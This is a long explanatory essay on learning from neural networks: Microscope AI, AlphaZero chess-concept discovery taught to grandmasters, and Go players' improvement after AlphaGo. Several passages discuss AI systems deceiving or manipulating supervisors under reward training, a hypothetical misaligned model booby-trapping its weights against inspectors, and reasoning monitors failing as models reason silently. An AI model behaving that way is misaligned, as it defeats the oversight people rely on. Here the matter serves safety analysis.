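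One reply is that the explanations may not hold in unusual situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work and cites its finding about language models that use only some of their neurons for each word. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in these models raised the loss by just 2.9%. The essay then points out that researchers started reverse engineering language models to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A label that fits a neuron on millions of ordinary web pages may not fit on a strange prompt, and the 2.9% increase could matter more there. A mathematician who read Gao's post raised the related possibility that researchers could find a good explanation for every small region of the data and still have none that covers all of it.

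Someone could agree with Cammarata about neurons and still think that explaining how billions of them work together will take longer than we have. Amodei's forecast of five to ten years was a bet, made when the tools were much less developed. AI systems that do interpretability research could speed up the work, but faster AI progress also leaves less time for it.

Some evidence already bears on Gao's claim that understanding lasts longer than tricks. Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning worked fairly well until newer models began to do more of the reasoning silently, which is the kind of failure Gao predicted. Nobody has yet shown that a mechanistic explanation survives such a change any better. In the closest result, a sparse model's bracket circuit suggested that long lists would fool ordinary models, and they did, but the sparse and ordinary models had similar ability. A better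 test would be to write down predictions from an explanation of one generation of models and check them on the next.

### What people want from the field

Two researchers could agree on all of this and still choose different projects. Someone who mainly wants to prevent a disaster in the next few years has good reason to work on monitors, even if full understanding is possible in twenty years. Someone who shares Olah's feeling that networks are beautiful has a reason to study them whether or not the results are ever useful. Both could learn from more evidence about neurons what they would be giving up, but that evidence won't settle which goal is better.

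The two sides may not be far apart in practice. The commenter who told Gao that full understanding was unattainable also wanted several of the ambitious projects to continue, because they might lead to new tools and were more likely to apply to very different systems. The commenter thought it quite plausible that the two of them hardly disagreed about what to do. They did disagree about whether to promise something that was probably impossible.

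Knowledge that people can reuse is easy to overlook in this dispute, because a team that judges all its work by safety has little reason to teach anyone chess or biology. Amodei does mention that AI systems predict DNA and protein sequences from patterns that give biologists little insight, and that interpretability has begun to help with this. Orgad and colleagues count learning from superhuman models as a way to shape future practice. By their standard, the chess experiment ranks among the field's best work, although it did not make a model safer or fully explain one.

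## The proposal to learn from models instead of running them

Microscope AI is a proposal to build models solely as a source of knowledge that people can reuse. Developers would train a network to predict a dataset, then inspect the network to find out what it had learned, and people would act on those findings. Nobody would use the model itself to take actions or give answers.

The idea became known through Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Hubinger wrote it after a long exchange with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, and warned that all of it was an interpretation of what Olah believed. Olah commented that the post was "a pretty accurate description", but said that the idea owed a lot to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen and that its name came from Nick Cammarata.

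Olah liked to explain the proposal with Google Translate. People normally use it to translate text, but to do that well, the network must have learned a great deal about how languages work. A microscope version would be an interface that gave linguists access to that knowledge.

In an earlier essay that Hubinger quotes, Olah compared looking into a network to looking through a telescope, which teaches people a little about telescopes and much more about the stars. Olah thought that understanding a model must imply understanding its data. This is only partly true, because an astronomer could understand everything in the transformer that predicted planetary orbits and still not know about gravity.

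### Why it seemed safer

According to Hubinger, Olah complained that people in AI safety talk a lot about avoiding a race to the bottom, yet seem to have accepted that somebody has to build agents, meaning AI systems that act in the world. Developers often train agents by trial and error, rewarding them for results. If an agent is rewarded after misleading a supervisor, this training can make it more likely to do so again. Training a model only to predict the next entry in a set of hospital records doesn't reward it for influencing the doctors who read them.

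One commenter on the post argued more precisely that safety depends on the model never working out what its own outputs will cause, so that it cannot choose an output in order to manipulate or deceive someone. This rules out systems like robot vacuum cleaners, which have to foresee what their motors will do, but a system that helps answer questions could work this way if its designers built the interface separately and did not let training shape it. Interpretability tools would be one such interface.

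The commenters disagreed about whether the proposal's safety comes from how the model is trained or how it is used. Several pointed out that developers could also train an agent, disconnect it and inspect what it had learned. Olah replied that agents trained by trial and error pose a much wider range of accident risks than predictive models do. Researchers later inspected AlphaZero, which had learned by playing, and took chess ideas from it, though a program that knows only chess poses relatively little risk.

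### Four levels of reuse

People can take very different amounts of knowledge from a model. Suppose a chess program is playing an endgame with little left on the board except kings and pawns. A pawn that reaches the far side becomes a queen, which usually wins. The program leaves its own king where it is and runs a pawn forward, and the enemy king chases the pawn but arrives too late. A player who studies this could reuse it at four levels:

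1. Copying a single output. She remembers the move and plays it if the same position comes up again.
2. Adopting a rule or cue. She decides to run the pawn whenever the enemy king is far away. This helps in new positions, but she has to guess how far is far enough.
3. Carrying out the procedure herself. She counts. If it is her turn and the pawn needs four moves, an enemy king within four steps of the pawn's final square can capture it there, while a king five steps away is too late.
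4. Understanding why it works well enough to adapt it. She knows that the count describes a race, and that it assumes the king has a clear path. If the king is four steps away along a diagonal, but one of its own pawns blocks that diagonal, the detour costs it a step. She runs her pawn even though the plain count says it will fail.

Copying doesn't carry over to new cases, so it is not strategy reuse. The cue, the count and an understanding of the count do carry over, and each needs a different test. Unfamiliar positions with a distant king would test whether the player has learned the cue. Positions where one step decides the result would test whether she can do the count, and positions with blocked paths would test whether she understands the count.

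She would have to take these tests without the program. *Agentivism* (2026), which proposes a theory of how people learn alongside AI, treats what people can still do with less support as the decisive evidence of learning. It cites research in which learners wrote better essays with AI help but showed no comparable gain in knowledge. Some AI tutors that led students through the steps of the reasoning helped them with new problems too.

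### Does inspection remove the danger?

If nobody runs the model, it can't act on the world. But anyone who has the weights can run it, so this protection depends on the developer choosing not to run it and on the weights being kept secure.

In 2020 Hubinger added a safeguard in which developers would use interpretability tools during training to check that the model was only predicting and had not started to optimise. Optimising here means searching for the actions that best achieve some goal. Hubinger admitted that prediction and optimisation may be hard to separate. To predict the moves of strong players well, a model may need to identify the best move, which must involve some kind of search.

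In the original comments, some readers worried that a model could manipulate people even after it was switched off. One had half-joked elsewhere about training a model in an underground bunker, cutting the power, and only then digging up the computer to inspect it. Even then, the reader wrote, an ambitious misaligned system could leave "manipulative booby-traps on its hard drive". Another suggested that people might be manipulated just by looking at the learned parameters. A third proposed training the model on an abstract game and telling it almost nothing about the universe, so that it could not tailor an attack to humans. The first reader thought this might be safer but would make the model far less useful, since it could not teach anyone the cause of Alzheimer's disease.

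For such a trap to work, the model would need to have aims of its own, expect an inspection and influence how training changes its weights. The commenters did not explain how a model trained only to predict would come to do all this. Their objection is a reason for caution with very capable models, but weak evidence against inspecting today's scientific ones.

A model with no aims can still mislead the people who study it. The pneumonia model's rule, that asthma goes with a lower risk of death, was true of the hospital records. Researchers who extracted the rule would have described it accurately, but a hospital that followed it could have killed patients. A doctor might have traced the rule to the extra treatment that patients with asthma got, but only by asking why asthma would protect anyone instead of simply adopting the cue. Microscope AI is therefore safest at the level of understanding,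 which is also the hardest level to reach.

### Competing with people who run the model

According to Hubinger, Olah agreed that agents would probably be more competitive than microscopes and was mostly betting on other uses of interpretability, above all checking models before release. Olah kept some hope that machine-learning researchers might turn away from agents. Hubinger added that a group of developers with a strong lead might be able to use only microscopes for quite some time.

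How much a developer gives up by not running the model depends on the task. In the later version of the proposal, Hubinger wrote that microscope AI would probably not help with fine motor control, or with small decisions so numerous that involving a person in each would be impractical. It would be more likely to help with a few important decisions, such as those of a chief executive, where the stakes justify the effort of human judgement. People could also use what they learned to build other, safer systems for the tasks they couldn't do themselves.

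In chess, a grandmaster who has learned a great deal from a program will still lose to an amateur who runs a strong one on a phone. The knowledge is valuable to grandmasters because the rules forbid them to consult a program during a game. Few companies have such a rule, so a company that relies only on what its staff can learn from a model is likely to fall behind one that runs the model.

Segerie argued in 2023 that microscope AI goes against almost every economic incentive, and also doubted that it would work. Segerie pointed out that Go players learn from programs by studying how they play, not by interpreting their weights. Segerie also divided the facts people might hope to find into three kinds. People can look up facts that are already written down. Finding most others takes experiments or active thought, which a passive model can't provide. The rest are unwritten patterns deep in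 the training data, and Segerie suspected that a model able to find these without exploring would have to be so capable that it was dangerous.

This argument is too pessimistic about patterns in data. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) examined a model that detects the disease from blood samples and found that it relied mainly on the lengths of DNA fragments. The researchers used this finding to build a simpler classifier that people can interpret. On a separate group of patients, it generalised better than the kinds of biomarker already reported in the literature. The original model was specialised, had learned from biological data, and did not need to be an agent. Segerie's point about experiments is stronger, but people can do the experiments themselves once they have a hypothesis from a model. This makes discovery slower, which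 brings back the problem of competition.

The method may also work least well on models that surpass human ability, from which people could learn the most. Olah expected networks to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, because their concepts would get clearer, and then harder again as they developed concepts that people don't have. When asked about the Go program AlphaGo Zero, Olah could only speculate, but hoped that people could understand its abstractions with enough effort. In some games, people have failed even to recognise that a better strategy was good.

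### Does the knowledge speed up AI development?

Hubinger asked whether this research would make AI more capable and answered that it probably would. Olah favored going ahead because he expected the harm and the benefit to come together. If researchers who understand their models can design better ones than an automated search can, AI will advance faster, but researchers will also start to build systems they understand. If automated search produces better models, the research won't bring that benefit, but it won't have sped up AI either.

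One commenter doubted that the two were so closely tied, because researchers who work by trial and error could use explanations of older models to narrow their search and then build stronger models that nobody understands.

Olah answered a similar point with an example from the image network InceptionV1, where neurons that detect curved 3D surfaces cluster in one particular place. This suggested that a designer could make a network better at curvature by adding neurons there. While Olah's team was working this out, someone else added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. Olah took this as a sign that understanding was still a long way from speeding up AI. But when Olah asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, almost all wanted to learn from it how to improve their models.

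Studying a network can teach people about a subject or about the network itself. Knowing that DNA fragments carry a sign of Alzheimer's won't make anyone's language model more capable, but the tools used to find this out might, since they work on other networks too. Goodfire's 2026 funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, offers a single platform for both scientific discovery and model design. It reports that training guided by interpretability halved a language model's hallucinations, the false statements it presents as fact. Reducing hallucinations makes the model both more reliable and a better product.

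### A tool for science in 2026

The proposal has survived mainly as a way of doing science. Sharkey and colleagues describe microscope AI as an alternative to methods such as statistical analysis, which can miss the complicated relationships a neural network picks up. They say current methods already allow versions of it, depending on what kind of insight a scientist wants. Most scientists still can't use it, because it takes expertise in machine learning and interpretability, and enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a new pattern.

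Goodfire, which raised $150 million in that funding round, calls its tools microscopes and describes their aim as "model-to-human knowledge transfer". A research group at Georgia Tech uses the same metaphor for its work on biological models in *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope*. Safety researchers seem less interested. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the survey from November 2026, describes six directions for interpretability, none of which is about learning from models. They include the pragmatic and ambitious directions, as well as automating the research and studying how models learn.

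Meanwhile, developers have built the agents that Olah hoped they might not need. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that agents have transformed programming over the past year and that scientific research may be next, with agents proposing hypotheses and designing experiments. The biggest question it raises for governments and funders is how to validate the many ideas to come. A laboratory that can test ten hypotheses a month gains little from an agent that proposes a thousand, unless it has a good way to choose among them. Inspecting a model could help scientists choose by showing which measurements a prediction depends on. They could then judge whether the pattern makes sense before paying for the experiment.

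## Teaching AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters

Researchers have identified chess ideas in a neural network's activations and had people try to use them. The network is part of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, without human games, and plays far better than any person. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each possible move and predicts the result of the game. AlphaZero uses the network in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before the program picks a move.

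### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Researchers first checked whether AlphaZero's network contained ideas that chess players already had, before anyone looked for new ones. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained probes for more than 100 human concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, how freely the pieces can move and how safe the king is. Software could label positions for each concept using short functions. The team took some of these functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more.

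The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept at every depth in the network, and repeated this for versions saved during a million steps of training. For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about step 32,000. After that, accuracy rose quickly with depth through roughly the first half of the network and then levelled off. Probes given only the raw board or an untrained network also did poorly, so AlphaZero must have learned to compute these concepts, or something close to them.

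A probe shows only a correlation, so the researchers also examined how the concepts related to AlphaZero's forecasts. They predicted the forecasts from the number of each kind of piece alone, which gave each kind a weight. After 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values beginners learn from textbooks. Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He judged that AlphaZero had first learned what the pieces were worth and then how to keep the king safe, which agreed with the probes.

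In games recorded between 1400 and 1800, White nearly always opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players widened their choice over the following centuries. AlphaZero, by contrast, started by treating all first moves as about equally good and narrowed its choice as it trained. Separate training runs did not always settle on the same moves. In one famous opening, Black has two replies that experts consider equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two other runs gave nearly as much to the other. A network's strong preference for a move therefore does not always mean that the move is better.

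McGrath and colleagues split the later layers' activations into factors without using labels, but couldn't explain most of the factors. Stockfish's count of material also became harder to read from these layers as AlphaZero grew stronger. They end the paper by asking whether people could learn something new from the network, beyond finding human knowledge in it.

Other chess networks show a similar pattern. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. However, what happens deep in a network is not necessarily foreign to people. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) finds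 that Maia-3, a model trained to imitate human players, also relies on deeper layers when asked to play like a stronger person.

### Knowledge that only the machine has

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues took up the question McGrath and colleagues left open. The two teams shared several members. A journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in 2025.

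The researchers write M for a machine's knowledge and H for human knowledge, including the abilities that come with each. The overlap, M ∩ H, includes the fact that a queen is worth more than a pawn. H − M is knowledge that only people have, which might include how to unsettle an opponent who is short of time. M − H is knowledge that only the machine has, which probes for human concepts miss because they can find only the overlap.

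The researchers' example of M − H is move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised Lee and the commentators. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) reports that AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000.

A program can be superhuman just because it calculates faster, which a person can't learn to do. Schut and colleagues wanted ideas that a person could learn. Chess suited this aim because centuries of games and books give a fair picture of what people already know about the game, and because a player's improvement is easy to measure.

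To check whether M − H was likely to contain anything, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. At layer 19, near the end of the main part of the network, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. In the layer that chooses moves, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The boards were no more varied in AlphaZero's games, so the extra directions came from how the network represented them.

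This is suggestive, but it measures H by what grandmasters have played. They may understand an idea but reject it, or rarely get a position where it works.

### Finding a concept in AlphaZero's search

Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and assumed that the network represents it as a direction in its activations. They were looking for the ideas behind plans, so they studied sequences of moves instead of single positions.

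The researchers began with two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess. At that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker. They kept positions where the two versions chose different moves. The stronger version had probably learned how to play these positions late in training, so that knowledge was unlikely to be basic.

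For each position, they ran AlphaZero's search and took the line of play that it judged best, along with a worse line that it had considered and rejected. They recorded the activations after each move in both lines. Then they looked for a vector *v* that scored the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

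Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's activation after *t* moves of the chosen line, *z*ₜ⁻ is the activation at the same point in the worse line, and *T* is the length of the lines. The L1 norm, ‖*v*‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*. Minimizing it pushes most of those numbers to zero, so the vector uses only a few parts of the activation. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so any working version has to require a positive gap between the lines.

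Suppose an activation had only three numbers. After one move, it is (3, 1, 2) in the chosen line and (1, 1, 3) in the worse one. After two moves, it is (4, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 2). The first number is higher by 2 in the chosen line both times. After one move, the second number is the same in both lines, and the third is lower in the chosen line. If the required gap is 1, the smallest vector that works is (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first number.

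Some plans are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For these plans, the researchers reversed the inequality, so that the concept was weaker along the chosen line. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between those might be arbitrary. They also added worse lines that branched off one or more moves later, which gave the vector more comparisons to satisfy.

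An activation at layer 19 has 16,384 numbers, and a few lines of play supply only a modest number of comparisons, so some vector will nearly always fit. A vector that fits one position may represent an idea or just something peculiar to that position, and the fit alone doesn't show which. To find out, the researchers looked for other positions, which they called prototypes, in which the same vector separated AlphaZero's choice from a worse line.

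In a prototype of one concept, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would capture with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

### Filtering out what nobody can learn or everybody knows

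The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. As the student, the researchers used the latest saved version whose moves matched the fully trained network's on fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. This version could play chess but did not seem to have learned the concept. They trained it to match the fully trained network's moves on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

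Students that trained on prototypes improved faster on the concept. In the cases the researchers plotted, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 iterations of self-play. Filtering by whether a student could learn the concept removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute that figure to the 20% rule for choosing a student, so it isn't the share of concepts they tried and failed to teach.

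Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The prototypes therefore seem to have been good chess training in general, and the particular concept may account for only part of the benefit.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers extracted a set of basic directions from the activations for AlphaZero's games and another set from those for human games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector by combining *k* directions from one set or the other:

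$$\text{novelty}=\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\|-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\|$$

The *u*ʰ are directions from human games, the *u*ᵃ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the amounts of each. If the best reconstruction has an error of 0.5 with the human directions and 0.3 with AlphaZero's, the novelty score is 0.2. A concept was kept only if its novelty score was positive for every value of *k* tested. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teachability test, and 17 or 18 would pass both tests.

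The novelty filter, like the comparison of ranks, compares AlphaZero with human games rather than with what human players know. Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty is partly subjective, since a new chess idea will usually be related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a lasting advantage. They hoped to find familiar ideas combined in ways, and used in positions, that people would not have thought of.

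### The study with four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four of the world's best players, all of whom had held world championship titles. Each player studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, the players looked for the best move in positions they had not seen. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases.

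Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. They had to find the common idea themselves, much as chess students do when a coach gives them a set of puzzles on one theme. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but only 24 to 32 were different because the second phase repeated earlier ones.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
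| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The journal's table lists the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit a final score of 7 out of 16 (44%). Together, the four players solved 13 puzzles before the lesson and 24 after it.

No two players studied the same concept, because the researchers wanted to test as many as possible. Scores in the last phase rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three, and fell for two. The failures are hard to interpret because the later puzzles may have been harder, the player may have overthought them, or people may be unable to learn that concept from four examples. Since only one player studied each concept, it is unknown whether another grandmaster would have learned it.

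### An idea that one player picked up

Schut and colleagues describe one of the more successful concepts. As far as they can put it into words, the idea is to use small tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often to improve the placement of one's own pieces. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterward.

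In one of the puzzles from the first phase, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 first. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. The detour gives Black an extra pawn move, but that move weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, although a queen is usually counted as nine points and the two pieces as six in total. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

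In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move. In one line that follows, White sacrifices a pawn from in front of its own king, which players learn not to do. The grandmaster got this puzzle wrong too, but after studying the line could explain how the queen move stopped a Black knight and supported the later sacrifice. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" and the pawn advance "not natural".

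Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what makes these two plans a single concept. They looked for clues by mapping how the vector related to concepts people had already named, and found links to gaining space on the board and recapturing pieces. These links give some sense of what the concept involves, but nobody could play the two positions correctly from them alone.

### How much the scores show

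Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, with too few people for firm statistical conclusions. They still report that players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a net 11 extra correct answers, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven.

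Chance is still not the most likely explanation for the improvement. The first grandmaster solved five of the 24 puzzles, all after the lesson. If those five had been randomly distributed among the 24, all of them would have come after the lesson about 2% of the time. The other three players each solved one to three more puzzles after the lesson than before, which would be unremarkable for any one of them.

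The cause of the gain is less clear because there was no control group. After a dozen positions in which the answer was a strange, quiet move, a strong player may start looking for such moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players look for unobvious ideas anyway. That may be true, but the first player's score of zero suggests that player could have looked harder. In the earlier tests with a network as the student, the researchers compared lessons on the concept with lessons on random positions. A similar comparison with people would have had some grandmasters study AlphaZero's play in positions unrelated to the concept before taking the same final test.

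That comparison would also show how much interpretability contributed. The researchers used the vectors to choose and group the examples, but the grandmasters saw only AlphaZero's moves, as anyone who studies its published games can. The grouping may have been essential to what they learned, or any set of positions where a stronger AlphaZero disagrees with a weaker one might teach as much. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, so the high rating Orgad and colleagues give it for validation seems a little generous.

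An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero judges positions far better than any grandmaster, but agreeing with it is not quite the same as playing well. McGrath and colleagues had found training runs that led to strong preferences for different moves of about equal value. The scores also don't show whether a player found the right move for the right reason.

Schut and colleagues did not test whether the players still knew the concepts later or used them in real games. They also did not describe the concepts to the players in words, since the method doesn't produce verbal descriptions. This avoided the problem that people may have no words for what a machine knows. But without a description, a grandmaster can't easily pass the idea on, and no one can easily check whether two players have learned the same thing.

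Of the four levels of reuse, the study went beyond copying, because the final puzzles were new. The results fit the second level, adopting a cue, and the cue might be as broad as "be suspicious of the natural move". Some of the comments suggest that the players understood particular plans well. To show that the players understood the concept, the researchers would have needed pairs of positions that look alike but where the plan works in only one. For example, a player who understands the queen sacrifice should play it when Black's pawn is on h6 but not when the pawn is on its starting square.

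People might get closer to this by trying their own moves against AlphaZero and seeing how it replies, as Schut and colleagues propose, instead of only reading its lines. A grandmaster who preferred the direct route to e3 could then find out what goes wrong with that route.

### Later work in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the grandmaster study. Researchers have instead improved on parts of it.

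Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a network in much more detail than Schut and colleagues had. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that began as a re-creation of AlphaZero, and split both its attention and non-attention layers into sparse features. Three chess players rated how consistently individual features and neurons responded to one kind of thing. Features from the non-attention layers averaged 4.15 out of 5, while neurons averaged 2.05. The researchers then traced the considerations behind each move by changing features and measuring how the move probabilities changed.

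In one position, White can give checkmate in one move, but the network, playing without search, gives that move a probability of only 28.8% and another move 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced this error to features that exaggerate the need to defend a pawn. People who learn from a superhuman network could therefore pick up its mistakes as well as its knowledge. Schut and colleagues were partly protected against this because they took their lines of play from AlphaZero's search, not from the network's move probabilities alone.

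A network's knowledge may also be narrower than it seems. Lomasov and colleagues point out that Schut and colleagues used only positions from standard chess. The transformer in their own study has a grandmaster's rating in standard chess but falls to nearly amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces in the starting position. Nobody has tested whether AlphaZero's concepts depend as much on familiar openings. If they do, a grandmaster who learned one would not be able to apply it much beyond positions from those openings.

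Press and Golubev tried to explain chess moves in words without looking inside the chess program. A language model proposes a motif, such as "the player to move is ahead in material", and writes a short piece of code that checks whether a position has it. Their system keeps the motifs that appear more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. To explain a move, it picks the motifs that best distinguish what follows the move from what follows a weaker alternative.

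The researchers also built a strict test of whether an explanation carries over to new positions. It uses three groups of positions: those after the right move, those after a wrong move, and those where the right move was followed by a mistake that lost the advantage. "Black has a pawn on d6" might be true in the first group and false in the second, but if it is also true in the third, it can't be the reason for the advantage. A motif's score is its accuracy on the group it handles worst. When the researchers simply asked Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's language models, for motifs, the average score was 3.1%, compared with 29.6% using their method.

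Fifteen titled players then compared explanations from the two approaches and preferred those from the new method 60% of the time. The margin of error runs from 49% to 71%, so it is just possible that the players had no overall preference. They judged which explanation was better, but nobody measured whether they had learned anything from it. Most of the common motifs, such as being ahead in material or having both bishops, belong to M ∩ H. Some are unusual, such as one that picks out positions where the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent than for the player. A person could learn to watch for that, though calculating it during a game would be slow.

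The closest thing to a new test on people is a 2026 study by Cui, Ling and Ng, which Press and Golubev describe. It turned lines of play from a chess program into written plans, then tested whether people and language models could use the plans when the opponent departed from those lines. This is harder than a puzzle in which the learner only has to find one move. However, the plans came from the program's moves, not from anything researchers had found in its activations.

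## Learning AI strategies by watching play and practising

Most people who have learned strategy from game-playing programs have never examined how one works internally. They have watched the program's games, played against it, or checked which move it rated best. An interpretability method meant to teach people something has to do better than this, so it matters how much people already learn in these ways.

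### Move 37

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

In 2016, AlphaGo surprised Lee Sedol with move 37, a shoulder hit. In a shoulder hit, a player places a stone diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of the AlphaGo team, who says that players learn from an early age to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, which leaves the opponent more territory along the side of the board. Players had thought that influence over the centre was not worth giving up that much territory.

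Silver says the move is now part of what Go players know. Players can't reuse it by copying it, because a position from that far into a game almost never comes up again. To try a fifth-line shoulder hit in a new game, a player has to judge whether the influence is worth the territory, and a single example helps little with that.

### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for signs that professionals had learned to choose better moves. They took more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any person, chose its own move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after its move and after the human one. The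 score for the human move was

$$100 - (w_{\text{AI}} - w_{\text{human}})$$

where the two values of *w* are those chances in per cent. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the human move gives 52%, the human move scores 97.

The scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose quickly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. A typical move improved by about 0.6 percentage points. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so these gains could add up to about 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved.

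The researchers also identified the first move in each game that made it different from every earlier game in the database. After 2016, professionals played this new move earlier in the game than the previous trend would suggest. These moves had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves, but the difference shrank to less than 0.1 points.

The timing suggests that AI was the cause, but the study had no comparison group. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) had already used South Korean professionals in military service as one. South Korean men must spend 18 to 24 months in the military before they turn 29, and players in service have little time or computing power to study with AI. The researchers measured how much worse each of 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals was than the move chosen by Leela Zero, another strong program.

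From March 2016, players could see AlphaGo's moves but not how it had chosen them. From October 2017, they could run Leela Zero themselves, and tools built on it showed the program's candidate moves, its predicted continuation of the game, and the chance of winning after each move. In the first period, professionals who could study with AI did not clearly improve more than those in military service. In the second, the gap between their moves and the program's shrank by 0.28 percentage points per move more than it did for those in service (standard error 0.09). Military service alone doesn't seem to explain this, since players who served before AlphaGo appeared made moves about as good as they had before serving.

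The researchers conclude that players learned from the program's reasoning and not from its moves alone. But the new tools also let players enter any position, including one from a game they had just lost, and see how much worse each mistake had made their position. That feedback could have helped even if they never found out why a move was good. Either way, players saw only the moves the program would play and how it rated the resulting positions. An interpretability method for Go would have to teach players more than they could learn by using a superhuman program to analyse any position, which is a much harder test than teaching them more than a collection of game records does.

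### Memorised answers or better judgement

In the larger study, Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had improved simply by memorising the programs' openings. The improvement remained when they left out the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the professionals' moves. It also appeared in moves made just after the opponent had departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence would have run out. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21 the sequence of play was new in 99% of games.

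These results make it unlikely that players were only repeating whole openings from memory, but they are weaker evidence against memorising shorter sequences. Go players learn many joseki, which are set sequences for a single corner of the board, and the same joseki can appear in an otherwise new game. Players may also have memorised a move that differs from KataGo's choice from another program.

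The earlier Korean study is another reason for caution, because professionals improved mainly in the first 50 moves, with no visible gain between moves 51 and 140, where their mistakes were largest. If AI had improved their general judgement, they should have played at least somewhat better in the middle of the game too. But the middle game may be harder to improve at, because positions vary so much and the fighting is so complicated.

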